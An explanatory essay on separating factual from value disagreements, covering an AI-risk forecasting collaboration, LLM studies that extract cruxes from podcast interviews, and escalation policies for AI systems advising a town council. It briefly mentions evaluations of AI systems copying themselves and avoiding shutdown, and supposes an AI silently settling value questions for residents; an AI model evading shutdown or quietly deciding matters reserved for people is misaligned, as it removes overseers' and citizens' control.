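The result comes from only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how the general public would respond. The groups may also have differed in personality. For example, the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines. But if good arguments were enough to produce agreement, people with this much time, skill and willingness to cooperate should have been more likely than most to agree.

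### What a crux is worth

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, which in this project meant questions that would usually be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The institute compared these questions by their *value of information*, a measure of how much a person can expect to learn from the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. This person thinks that a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the person's forecast will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7 percent. These numbers have to fit together:

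25% = 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%

The right-hand side is the average of the forecasts the person may end up with, weighted by how likely each is. It must equal the present forecast. If it came to 20 percent, the person would already expect to become less worried, and so should be less worried now. A question is therefore useful if its answer could move people a long way, not if they expect it to move them in a particular direction. In the example, the forecast has a 20 percent chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80 percent chance of rising by 4.7 points, so it would move up or down by about 7.5 points on average.

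The most informative question possible would be to ask an oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Other questions can be compared with that one using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a person is sure of the answer and highest when the chances are even. Learning whether the event in the example happened would remove, on average, about 5 percent as much uncertainty as the oracle's answer. Suppose a skeptic starts at 1 percent and would move to 3.37 percent if an event with a 20 percent chance happened, or to 0.41 percent if it didn't. Learning the outcome would remove, on average, about 9 percent of the skeptic's uncertainty. For at least half the participants in each group, the project found a question at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as the oracle's answer.

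The answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing them closer together. Suppose one person from each group considers whether researchers will find, by 2030, that an AI system can avoid being shut down. The numbers below are invented.

| | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance that researchers find this ability | 60% | 20% | |
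| Forecast of catastrophe if they do | 31% | 3% | 28 points |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they don't | 16% | 0.5% | 15.5 points |

If the skeptic is right about the chance of such a finding, the gap will average 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 15.5 = 18 points. If the concerned person is right, it will average 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 15.5 = 23 points. Both averages are below the current 24 points, even though a positive finding would widen the gap. The gap shrinks on average only because the two people disagree about how likely the finding is. If they agreed on that, each would expect their own forecast to stay the same on average, and the expected gap would remain 24 points.

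Rosenberg and colleagues are exploring a measure called *counterpart credences*, which is close to a swap test for a single belief. The measure is how far one side would move, on average, if the other side were right about how likely a crux is. In the invented example, the concerned person would move from 25 to 19 percent, and the skeptic from 1 to 2 percent.

The best shared crux in the actual project was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. METR, then known as ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The skeptics would take a real demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants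 from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

This is a small effect for the best crux that 22 people could find in eight weeks, but a much larger one may not have been possible. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if people expected a single question to remove most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. The two sides were also uncertain about different things. The concerned group's strongest cruxes tended to be about whether research would succeed in making AI systems safe, and the skeptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Evidence that would change one group's views might therefore have little effect on the other's.

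Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could mean people follow their group, as identity-protective cognition would predict. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence.

The main results won't be known until 2030, when most of the questions resolve. A question like the one about METR can have a positive answer at any time before then, but a negative one only at the deadline. The answers will show which group made better short-term forecasts, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in that group's forecast for 2100.

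### Why only Denver reached a decision

In Denver, experts could rate the bullets at once, and the council and police department had the authority to choose one. Mazur ended his trial with a clearer list of claims than he started with, but he had no study that tested them, and nobody had the power to make the two sides take part. The forecasters were willing to take part, but the strongest evidence about a catastrophe by 2100 won't exist for decades.

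More discussion can't always make up for missing evidence. MacCoun describes a simple model in which a group finds the right answer if any of its members does. If each member has a probability *p* of finding it, a group of *r* people has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ. For 22 people who each have a 10 percent chance, that is about 90 percent. The model assumes that everyone recognizes the right answer when they hear it. In experiments, a correct answer usually needs some support from other members before the group adopts it, and when people share no method of checking answers, the majority tends to prevail whether or not it is right. The forecasters had no shared way to check an argument about 2100, so one of them could have had the right argument and failed to convince the others.

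The dispute over AI risk was almost entirely factual, and it hardly narrowed. The officials in Denver settled their dispute, though they may have kept all their differences over values. Evidence could in principle settle a factual disagreement, but knowing that a disagreement is factual doesn't help much in predicting how long that will take. If the council has to decide before then, it can vote on the weights, but voting on the forecast won't make it more accurate.

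## Can language models find where two sides part ways?

The forecasters in the AI-risk project spent eight weeks working out where they disagreed. Few people in public disputes will do that, but many have already explained their views at length in interviews, hearings and articles. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to compare such explanations, even when the speakers have never met. The models also label each point of disagreement as a matter of fact, definition or value. An AI system meant to escalate only the remaining value disagreements would have to get those labels right.

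### From interviews to premises

Koçak and colleagues studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host interviews researchers, executives and writers, usually for two or three hours. They used nearly 500 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and decided on the final version. The method works like this:

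1. The models summarize what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out the host and all other subjects.
2. From the summary, they extract each conclusion and link it to the premises behind it. The result is a *reasoning chain*, which typically has five premises.
3. They label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation.
4. They add premises that the speaker did not state but that the argument needs.
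5. They sort the conclusions by topic and attitude, and pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, unless both come from the same speaker.
6. They ask whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
7. In the remaining pairs, they look for *divergences*, which are incompatible claims about the same thing, one from each chain. They label each divergence with one of the five types.
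8. They ask whether each divergence would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it would, it is *derivative*, and if not, it is a *root*.

The last step matters because one underlying disagreement can produce many apparent ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for developers to add safeguards as they go. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves until nobody can control them. The models listed seven divergences between the two men, but marked four as ones that would disappear if the men agreed on how AI will develop. One of the four was whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine or building a perpetual motion machine.

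Step 6 removed many pairs. On existential risk, 82 percent of the optimist-pessimist pairs really disagreed, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on AI companionship. Someone can consistently believe both that AI companions relieve loneliness and that they will be used to manipulate people, so an optimist and a pessimist about companionship may not disagree.

### Altman and Dalio on jobs

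Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, concluded that AI will eliminate some jobs, improve others and create new ones, and that the change is no cause for concern. Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, concluded that automation is good on average but divides society so badly that it calls for an emergency plan. The models found four divergences and classified all of them as roots. Asterisks mark premises that the speaker did not state.

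| Type of root | Altman's premise | Dalio's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | AI will make society, and individuals, much richer. | Automation creates gaps in wealth and opportunity. |
| Causal | AI will create jobs that people can't yet imagine. | The unequal effects of automation will last unless governments act.* |
| Evaluative | It is good to move people from worse jobs to better ones. | Polarization and unequal education are serious harms.* |
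| Evaluative | It is good to move people from worse jobs to better ones. | A change that hurts many people is an emergency even if the average person gains.* |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence could presumably settle the disagreements about causes, while those about values will require negotiation. They consider this a rare case in which values matter as much as mechanisms.

The evaluative roots are doubtful, though. The models supplied three of Dalio's four premises, including both of his value judgments. Those judgments are also compatible with Altman's, since most people would agree that better jobs are good and that polarization is harmful. They are therefore not divergences under the method's own definition. Altman might agree that there was an emergency if he came to believe that a few people would get most of the gains and that new jobs would not replace the old ones. The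 whole dispute would then be factual. If he still saw no cause for concern, part of the dispute would be about values, but his chain doesn't show how he would respond.

The two men may also have had different technology in mind, because Dalio's interview came out 313 episodes before Altman's.

### What divided the guests

The table shows how the root divergences split by type in three debates. The figures in parentheses are each type's share of all the premises in the chains. The root divergences would split in these proportions if people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise.

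| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluation | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

The first three types, which are all factual, made up about 85 percent of the roots on existential risk, 93 percent on jobs and 60 percent on companionship. The guests often mentioned current facts but rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed much more about what AI will do and why.

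On existential risk, the most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans (14 chains from 12 speakers). Optimists most often replied that nothing in current research leads to superintelligence soon (10 chains from 10 speakers), or that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans. On jobs, optimists argued that automating routine tasks has historically moved people into better work. Some pessimists answered that this pattern will not repeat, because AI can now do the thinking as well.

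Values played a larger part in the companionship debate. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who runs a companion app, gave figures showing that most conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute them, but he preferred real human contact. However, the share of evaluations was only 4 percentage points higher among the roots than among the premises, with a margin of error from −9 to +17 points. The 255 pairs in this comparison came from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, so a few unusual guests could have produced the difference.

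The results also depend on the questions. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, so a debate about whether AI will cause it leaves little room for disagreement about values. If the guests had discussed how much risk of extinction to accept in exchange for curing diseases, more of the roots would probably have been evaluations. The guests were also mostly experts or people close to the field, on a podcast that favors technical arguments. Residents discussing a data center in their town might disagree about different things.

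A count of roots also gives every root equal weight. Like the factual share of a gap, it doesn't show who would change sides.

### Values that nobody stated

The models had to supply 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises and 39.7 percent of the definitions, compared with about 9 percent of the current facts and 5 percent of the forecasts. They supplied these by assuming each argument was meant to be coherent and inferring what it needed.

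Often more than one premise would complete an argument. Suppose a resident says, "Cameras would record every journey we make, so the council shouldn't install them." The missing premise could be that being recorded is bad in itself, which is an evaluation, or that the police will misuse the record, which is a prediction. The resident's words fit both, so whether a model reports a value disagreement or a factual one with the cameras' supporters depends on which premise it supplies.

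Koçak and colleagues consider the objection that their method might miss conflicts over values that speakers don't mention. They answer that the models recover unstated values, and that the human adversarial collaboration on AI risk also found little moral conflict. The first answer depends on how accurately the models guess those values. The second is weak because the collaboration asked people how likely a catastrophe was, so it was bound to find mostly factual disagreement.

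The models' answers may also reflect guesses based on a speaker's reputation. Their descriptions of the divergences use the guests' first names, so the models evidently had information about who was speaking. A model trained on a lot of text about Yampolskiy might attribute to him a premise that he has defended elsewhere but did not rely on in the interview.

### Are the labels right?

Two doctoral students checked part of the method. They extracted their own chains from 30 of the summaries, then looked at the models' chains for the same summaries and said whether they were satisfied, whether the models had made anything up, and whether anything important was missing. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. After Koçak and colleagues produced a new version, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found any invented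 content.

This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. But GPT-4.1 wrote the final summaries, and the students did not compare them with the interviews. The students were also not asked whether the divergences were real, which ones were roots, or whether the fact and value labels were correct.

Koçak and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in about 70 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the debate. When they did, they gave it the same type 83 to 87 percent of the time. This shows that the labels are fairly consistent, but two models with similar training could make the same mistake.

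Some of the published labels look wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, imagines AI systems taking part in meetings as realistic team members. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls AI that captures human intimacy a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction. The models labeled this root factual, but "weapon of mass destruction" is a mixed claim, because it both describes what the technology can do and condemns it. Another root, between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about whether arguments for existential risk can be tested. The models labeled that factual too. But among similar disputes outside the five types, the researchers reclassified disagreements about what counts as good evidence as evaluative.

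*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared a model's labels of fact and value with people's. GPT-5.1 sorted posts from an online debating forum by whether the main claim was about a fact, a value or a policy, and two of the researchers independently labeled 100 of the posts. The study measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when two labelers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

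| Who labeled the posts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One person and the other | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 and one person | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 and the other person | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 and another model, GLM-5.2 (all posts) | 0.75 |

If the two people used each of the three labels about as often as GPT-5.1 did, a kappa of 0.45 means they agreed on roughly 64 of the 100 posts, compared with about 35 expected by chance. GPT-5.1 therefore did about as well as a person, but on a task where people often disagree. The models agreed with each other more than the two people did, which may only reflect shared tendencies. In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues asked eight models whether a reply would change the post writer's mind. Kappa between the models' predictions and the writers' actual reactions was at most 0.18, while kappa between models was as high as 0.55.

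Labeling premises could be easier than labeling whole posts, because a premise usually makes only one claim, but someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two people counted the arguments in 50 legal texts and agreed on the number for only one, because one of them divided arguments more finely. The podcast study has the same problem. Its 30 summaries yielded 109 chains in one version and 200 in the next, and two of the three roots between LeCun and Yampolskiy involve the same premise, that humanity would get no second chance. Counting those two as one root would change the percentages.

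The wording of the prompt also matters. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy on a related task, classifying arguments about abortion, ranged from 71 to 79 percent depending on which of four prompts it received. Koçak and colleagues revised their prompts many times to suit their models and these interviews, and advise anyone applying the method elsewhere to do the same.

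A convincing test would have people with different politics label a random sample of divergences without seeing the models' answers. Where those people agree with each other, their labels would be a fair standard for the models. Researchers could also ask the speakers themselves. For example, they could ask Altman whether he would see an emergency if Dalio were right about who gains and whether new jobs appear. If he said yes, the evaluative labels would be wrong.

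Researchers could also invent two speakers, fix their beliefs and weights as in the speed camera examples, write an argument for each, and see whether the models find the right source of disagreement. Some speakers should hide a value behind a doubt about the facts, as B did by claiming to expect only 2 lives saved. No method can reliably detect this from B's words alone, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that what people say may not be the reasoning that led them to their opinion.

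### Does a model's politics affect its labels?

A model with a political leaning might treat one side's values as facts and the other side's facts as opinions. The available evidence is indirect, because the experiments tested related judgments, not how models sort claims into facts and values.

Naming the speaker can change how a model labels a statement. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) had models label political statements from Austria as positive, neutral or negative. Adding the name of the Green Party made the models about 46 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive. In an earlier study, the same change had shifted human coders' labels by 22 points. Newer models may be less affected, but the result is a good reason to hide speakers' names before asking for labels.

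An assigned persona can also affect labels. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had models detect harmful content while playing people with different politics. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but left-leaning personas were more likely than right-leaning ones to call content harmful. Models playing people with similar politics also agreed with each other more, especially in larger models. "Harmful" is a mixed claim, much like "vulnerable", so a persona could plausibly also change where a model draws the line between fact and value. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given partisan personas became more polarized in which political messages they endorsed.

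Models without a persona may be less prone to motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with models in place of people, and the models did not appear to reproduce the human pattern. That is mildly reassuring, but a model could still consistently favor one side without reasoning like a human partisan.

Anyone using these methods could easily check for bias by having a model label the same premises several times, with the names removed and under opposing personas. Labels that change would need a closer look, perhaps from a human reviewer. The check could still miss errors that every persona makes, since they all run on the same model.

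### Holding the facts fixed

*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes one argument and shows how people with different worldviews might respond to it. This is nearly the reverse of the swap test, because the tool keeps the argument's stated premises and changes the values.

The tool contains profiles of six worldviews: libertarian, religious-conservative, ecological social-democratic, populist-nationalist, communist and neo-reactionary. Each profile lists weighted values, principles and definitions. "Freedom", for example, means the absence of coercion to the libertarian and the ability to flourish to the social democrat. Given an argument for a universal basic income, the tool extracts the claim and its premises and checks whether the premises support the claim. It then compares the claim with the principles of up to three worldviews the user has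 chosen. A language model writes each worldview's response and explains whether they differ in their values, their ranking of shared values, their definitions or their assumptions.

Three philosophy students and 52 other people, mostly from academic fields such as political science and computer science, tried the tool. The larger group rated how well they understood the explanations of disagreement at 4.07 out of 5, and the quality of the extracted claims at 6.67 out of 10. But people can find an explanation clear even if it is wrong, and Stieger and colleagues left the correctness of the explanations for future work.

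The profiles were harder to validate. The tool scores each worldview on 16 ideological dimensions, and the philosophy students rated how important each dimension was to that worldview. Their ratings correlated with the tool's scores at only 0.33. In 39 percent of cases, the students' ratings also differed from one another by 5 points or more on a 10-point scale. All the participants described themselves as centrists, so nobody who held one of the six worldviews judged whether its profile was fair.

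A profile can suggest why libertarians in general might oppose a basic income, but a particular libertarian may oppose it for another reason, such as a belief that it would cause inflation. The profiles also mix values with assumptions about how the world works, so a difference between two responses may not be a disagreement about values. The tool is probably most useful for finding questions to ask real opponents.

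### Asking a model for its own cruxes

A model that advises on a decision relies on answers to smaller questions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can name their cruxes in advance. They define a crux as a sub-question on which separate runs of the same model disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. If a model could name its cruxes in advance, people could look into them before it recommended anything.

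Researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 other events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, about 30 times each. They asked a model in advance which factual questions the forecasts would disagree on. Then they had a model compare the finished forecasts in pairs and list the questions on which they disagreed. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the advance list included whether free throws would decide the result. The disagreements found in the finished forecasts included whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

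To compare the lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each and grouped the ones that amounted to the same question. A group counts as shared if it contains cruxes from both lists. Some sharing would happen by chance. For example, if two of 50 cruxes match, randomly shuffling the labels that show which list each crux came from will give the two different labels about 51 percent of the time. The researchers therefore compared the real share with the average over many shuffles. They did the same for cruxes taken from a single finished forecast.

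| | Groups shared with the many-run list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Other events, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Other events, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

In 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 other events, the cruxes the model listed in advance matched the real ones less often than chance. This means that the cruxes on each list mostly resembled others on the same list, so the model predicted different disagreements from the ones that occurred. It doesn't mean that the model had identified the real cruxes and left them out. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third but did not increase the overlap.

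Reading one finished forecast worked better, but still missed most of the cruxes in the basketball games. Five runs found 61 percent of the distinct cruxes that all nine found together, and seven runs found 83 percent. Reber and colleagues recommend comparing many runs for important decisions, and they reduced the cost by using a small model to match the cruxes.

The models failed, but how badly is less certain. The models that named the cruxes were small, and for events other than basketball, they saw only the question, not the web pages that the forecasts drew on. For the basketball games, each run used only one of three reports on each team, so two runs could disagree about the 23 turnovers because only one report mentioned them. The study also counted every crux equally. Free throws may matter more to a game than one old statistic, and if so, the advance list was more useful than its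 score suggests.

All the cruxes in this study were factual. Comparing runs could also reveal a value judgment, but only if the runs differed on it, because a premise shared by every run is not a crux by this definition. Suppose a model advising the town council counts the loss of privacy as equal to 4 lives a year in every run. Even if half the residents would put the figure at 12, comparing runs would not reveal the disagreement, so someone would have to ask the residents.

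## Which part of a dispute should an AI send to people?

AI companies and the US government have published rules on how models should handle evidence and contested values. These rules mostly govern models' answers to users and contain much less about which decisions a system should leave to people.

### What the present rules cover

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should be as confident as the evidence warrants, even if official scientific or government bodies disagree, and should admit what it doesn't know. On political topics, it should be accurate, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions. Where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", it should try to present several points of view. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

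Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls this attitude to contested questions "professional reticence". It also points out that reticence is not philosophically neutral, since it resembles the political liberalism of John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with very different beliefs could share.

OpenAI announced a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organized around five values, including honesty and supporting human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists the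 headings of an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells US agencies to write two principles into their contracts when they buy language models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must give their staff a way to report answers that break these principles.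 The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

So a model that follows any of these rules should state clear evidence plainly, admit when evidence is uncertain, and avoid pushing its own view on contested values. For a model that is only writing a report, it may not matter much whether people disagree about facts or values, since Askell and Carlsmith recommend presenting several perspectives either way. A system that makes decisions has to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, because another study might settle an argument about crashes but won't settle one about how much privacy matters.

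Askell and Carlsmith come closest to a rule on escalation when they imagine Claude discovering, partway through a task, that the company it is working for is running a massive fraud. They say it should generally raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue, rather than take drastic action on its own. They add that it should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, as a surgeon should refuse an operation beforehand rather than stop in the middle. But this advice is for cases where Claude suspects something is wrong. A council that asks for a plan for 20 speed cameras is doing nothing suspicious, and Claude could choose the sites and decide how long to keep the records without anyone noticing that it had made a choice about privacy.

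OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even if some people would object to the outcome. Residents aren't part of that chain unless the council includes them, so if the company that wrote the council's software has already decided how much privacy matters, the model may simply apply that company's judgment.

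### Four policies

A council could choose among at least four escalation rules, which differ in who settles the facts and when residents decide.

| Policy | Who settles how many lives the cameras save? | When do residents decide how much privacy matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate every contested question | Residents | Always |
| Send facts to experts and values to the public | A panel of experts | Always |
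| Settle the facts and escalate all value questions | The AI system | Always |
| Escalate only the value remainder | The AI system | Only if they would still disagree about the cameras after accepting the same facts |

Sending every disputed premise to people ensures that the AI never quietly decides for them. But a vote can't settle whether cameras prevent crashes, and residents who must vote on dozens of premises will soon stop reading them. The policy also gives people a reason to dispute even well-supported figures, because a group that wants to delay the cameras only has to contest another one.

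Denver followed the second policy when ballistics experts rated bullets and officials chose the weights. A panel of experts is easier to hold accountable than a model because residents can question the experts and the council can replace them. However, experts' value judgments can enter their ratings, and experts in a bitter dispute may refuse to take part, as they did over power lines.

The public may also have something to add on factual questions, so an AI shouldn't send all of them only to experts. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that disagreement can improve answers to complex factual questions, and not only subjective ones as is commonly thought, partly because people with different experiences bring different evidence. They cite systems that are more likely to mislabel posts in African American English as toxic,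 and blame methods that discard minority opinions when preparing training data. Cyclists who have had several near misses at a junction may likewise know something that the crash records don't show. An expert panel or AI system should therefore ask residents for evidence, even if it doesn't let them vote on the conclusion.

The third policy is faster, because a model can read the studies in minutes. But it sends people value questions whose answers make no difference to the decision. Suppose the cameras save ten lives a year. Half the residents think the loss of privacy is as bad as losing four lives, and the other half think it is as bad as losing five, so they all want the cameras. Holding a vote on whether four or five is correct would waste their time and might start a quarrel.

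Under the fourth policy, the system would skip that vote. It would hold one if half the residents considered the loss of privacy as bad as losing twelve lives, because they would oppose the cameras even after accepting that the cameras save ten. This policy makes the best use of people's attention, but the system can't ignore residents until a disagreement appears. It needs some idea of the weights people hold, which a survey would often provide, to know that there is no value remainder. It may also need to check again when the evidence changes, because the remainder depends on which facts turn out to be true.

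### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar division for governments, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy when betting markets clearly estimated that the policy would raise that measure.

A town could use the same method. The council might adopt a score that loses one point for every road death and a tenth of a point each time an official misuses the driving records. Traders would then buy and sell two contracts, each of which pays more the higher the town's score is over the next five years. The first is valid only if the council installs the cameras, and the second only if it doesn't. Once the council decides, anyone who traded the invalid contract gets their money back. If traders pay clearly more for the first contract,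 they expect the town to score higher with cameras, and the council installs them.

Markets are attractive because traders lose money if they let their loyalties affect their estimates. Even small payments for correct answers reduce the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions, and a market offers much larger ones. But comparing prices can mislead. Suppose traders think the council will install cameras only if crashes become much more common. The contract for installing them then pays out only when the roads are dangerous, so it may be cheap even if cameras would make those roads safer. The council could avoid this by sometimes choosing at random and letting the contracts count only in those cases, though a random decision would be hard to defend to voters.

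Hanson's scheme is closer to the third policy than to the fourth, because the representatives settle the values for every decision, even decisions everyone would have agreed on anyway. An AI system could estimate the facts instead of the market, at a much lower cost. But it would not lose money by being wrong, so someone would have to track the accuracy of its estimates.

### Conditional questions

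Hanson's representatives state their values before anyone knows which policy will win. A council can do something similar by asking residents *conditional questions*, such as "If the cameras save ten lives a year, should we install them?" People can answer that without agreeing on how many lives the cameras will really save. Asking about several numbers shows how the verdict depends on the facts. Suppose a survey of residents gives these results:

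| If the cameras save this many lives a year: | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents who want them | 12% | 35% | 55% | 78% |

If a study then finds that the cameras save between 8 and 12 lives, a majority wants them at every number in that range. Many residents still disagree, but the council has already asked them the value question and can act on the answer. If the study can only narrow the number to between 3 and 10, most residents would refuse the cameras at the low end of the range and accept them at the high end. The council must then either get better evidence or decide whether to take the risk.

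It helps to ask residents for their standards before the study is finished, because they have less reason to adjust them to help their side win if they don't yet know the result. Some will do it anyway, since an opponent who expects the study to find ten lives saved can claim to require fifty.

The question also has to specify details other than the number of lives, such as how long the police will keep the records. A resident who imagines a week may answer differently from one who imagines ten years. Others will reject the premise and answer as though the cameras saved the two lives a year that they consider realistic. People may also predict their own reactions badly, as in the Californian survey on the death penalty. The council could ask some of the same residents again after the study comes out, to see whether they keep to their earlier answers.

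Asking about every relevant fact is impractical, since even two facts with four possible values each produce 16 combinations. The system can reduce the number by asking only about facts that could plausibly change someone's verdict.

### When the facts decide everything

An AI system that sends people only the value disagreements left after it has estimated the facts still has a great deal of power. In the town where some residents want the cameras if they save at least four lives and others only if they save at least five, everyone wants them if the system reports that they save ten, and nobody does if it reports two. In both cases the system's estimate decides the matter without a vote. The system has the most power when people's values are closest together, because the fewest estimates then lead to a vote.

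An AI's mistakes may also spread further than an expert's. Askell and Carlsmith mention this as a reason for Claude to be cautious, since it can repeat the same error in many conversations. If 300 councils consult the same model and it has misread the main study of speed cameras, all 300 may make the same wrong decision. If each council consulted its own panel of experts instead, at least some panels would probably notice the error.

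The system's developers can limit this power by publishing its findings in a form that people can check. The findings should include the estimate, the studies behind it, the evidence against it, and the number at which the verdict would change. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that people who disagree exchange the reasons for their judgments as well as the judgments. A resident who sees only the estimate of "ten lives" has no way to object that it depends on crash records from a single unusually bad year.

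Most residents won't read any of this, so people should also review any fact that is both decisive and uncertain. Suppose the decision changes between 4 and 5 lives. If credible estimates run from 9 to 11, reviewing them adds little, because no likely error would change the decision. If they run from 3 to 11, the council should have people examine the evidence before it acts, preferably including reviewers chosen by each side. Reviewers short of time may just approve whatever the system found, so it's better to show them the evidence before the system's conclusion.

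With these safeguards, the objection is not a reason to abandon the fourth policy. It applies equally to the third policy, and an expert panel that settled the facts would have much the same power. But the objection does mean that leaving value questions to people is not enough to keep them in control of a decision.

### Disputes about the sorting

Before a system can settle the facts, it has to decide which questions are factual. Suppose residents complain that the cameras would "invade privacy". The system might treat this as a legal question, find that no law forbids recording license plates on a public road, and report that the complaint is mistaken. It would then have decided a value question against the residents without their knowing. Such mistakes are likely because both models and people often differ on how to label a claim.

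The council could let residents challenge the sorting and have people, rather than the system, rule on each challenge. To prevent opponents from challenging everything, it could require them to show that a different reading of the premise might change the verdict. For mixed claims, the system can often test this itself by working out the result under each reading. If the council would make the same decision under every reading of "invade privacy", nobody has to settle what the phrase means.

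When it is unclear whether a question is one of fact or value, sending it to people is often safest, since at worst they answer a question they could have looked up. But if residents vote on whether cameras prevent deaths and get the answer wrong, people may die. The system should therefore give residents its evidence along with the question.

### When the losers reject the findings

People who lose a vote may accept the result as fair even though they still think the majority is wrong, but people have little reason to accept a decision based on a finding they don't believe. If the council installs cameras because a system found that they save ten lives, opponents who think the true number is two will feel that they lost because of an error. They also have a motive to look for faults in the study, as some of Khanna and Sood's participants seem to have done.

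A conditional vote can help here too. Residents could agree in advance that the council will install cameras if a particular study finds at least eight lives saved, and each side could approve the study's design. The opponents might still doubt the result, but they would have lost under a rule they helped write. The losing side in a contested election often accepts the count for a similar reason.

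This works only if both sides trust some common source enough to agree on a study. If they don't, the system can't settle the facts without taking a side. It should then send the whole decision to people and tell them which facts the two sides dispute and why neither trusts the other's sources.

### Weak evidence and the choice of risk

Sometimes the evidence available by the deadline shows only that the cameras would save between 0 and 12 lives a year. The council then has to decide whether to risk installing cameras that save no one or risk refusing cameras that would have saved 12 people a year. An AI system could hide this choice by reporting the midpoint, six lives, as though it were a finding. Residents who would give up their privacy to save four or five lives a year would then all seem to support the cameras, though some of them might not give it up for only a chance of saving anyone.

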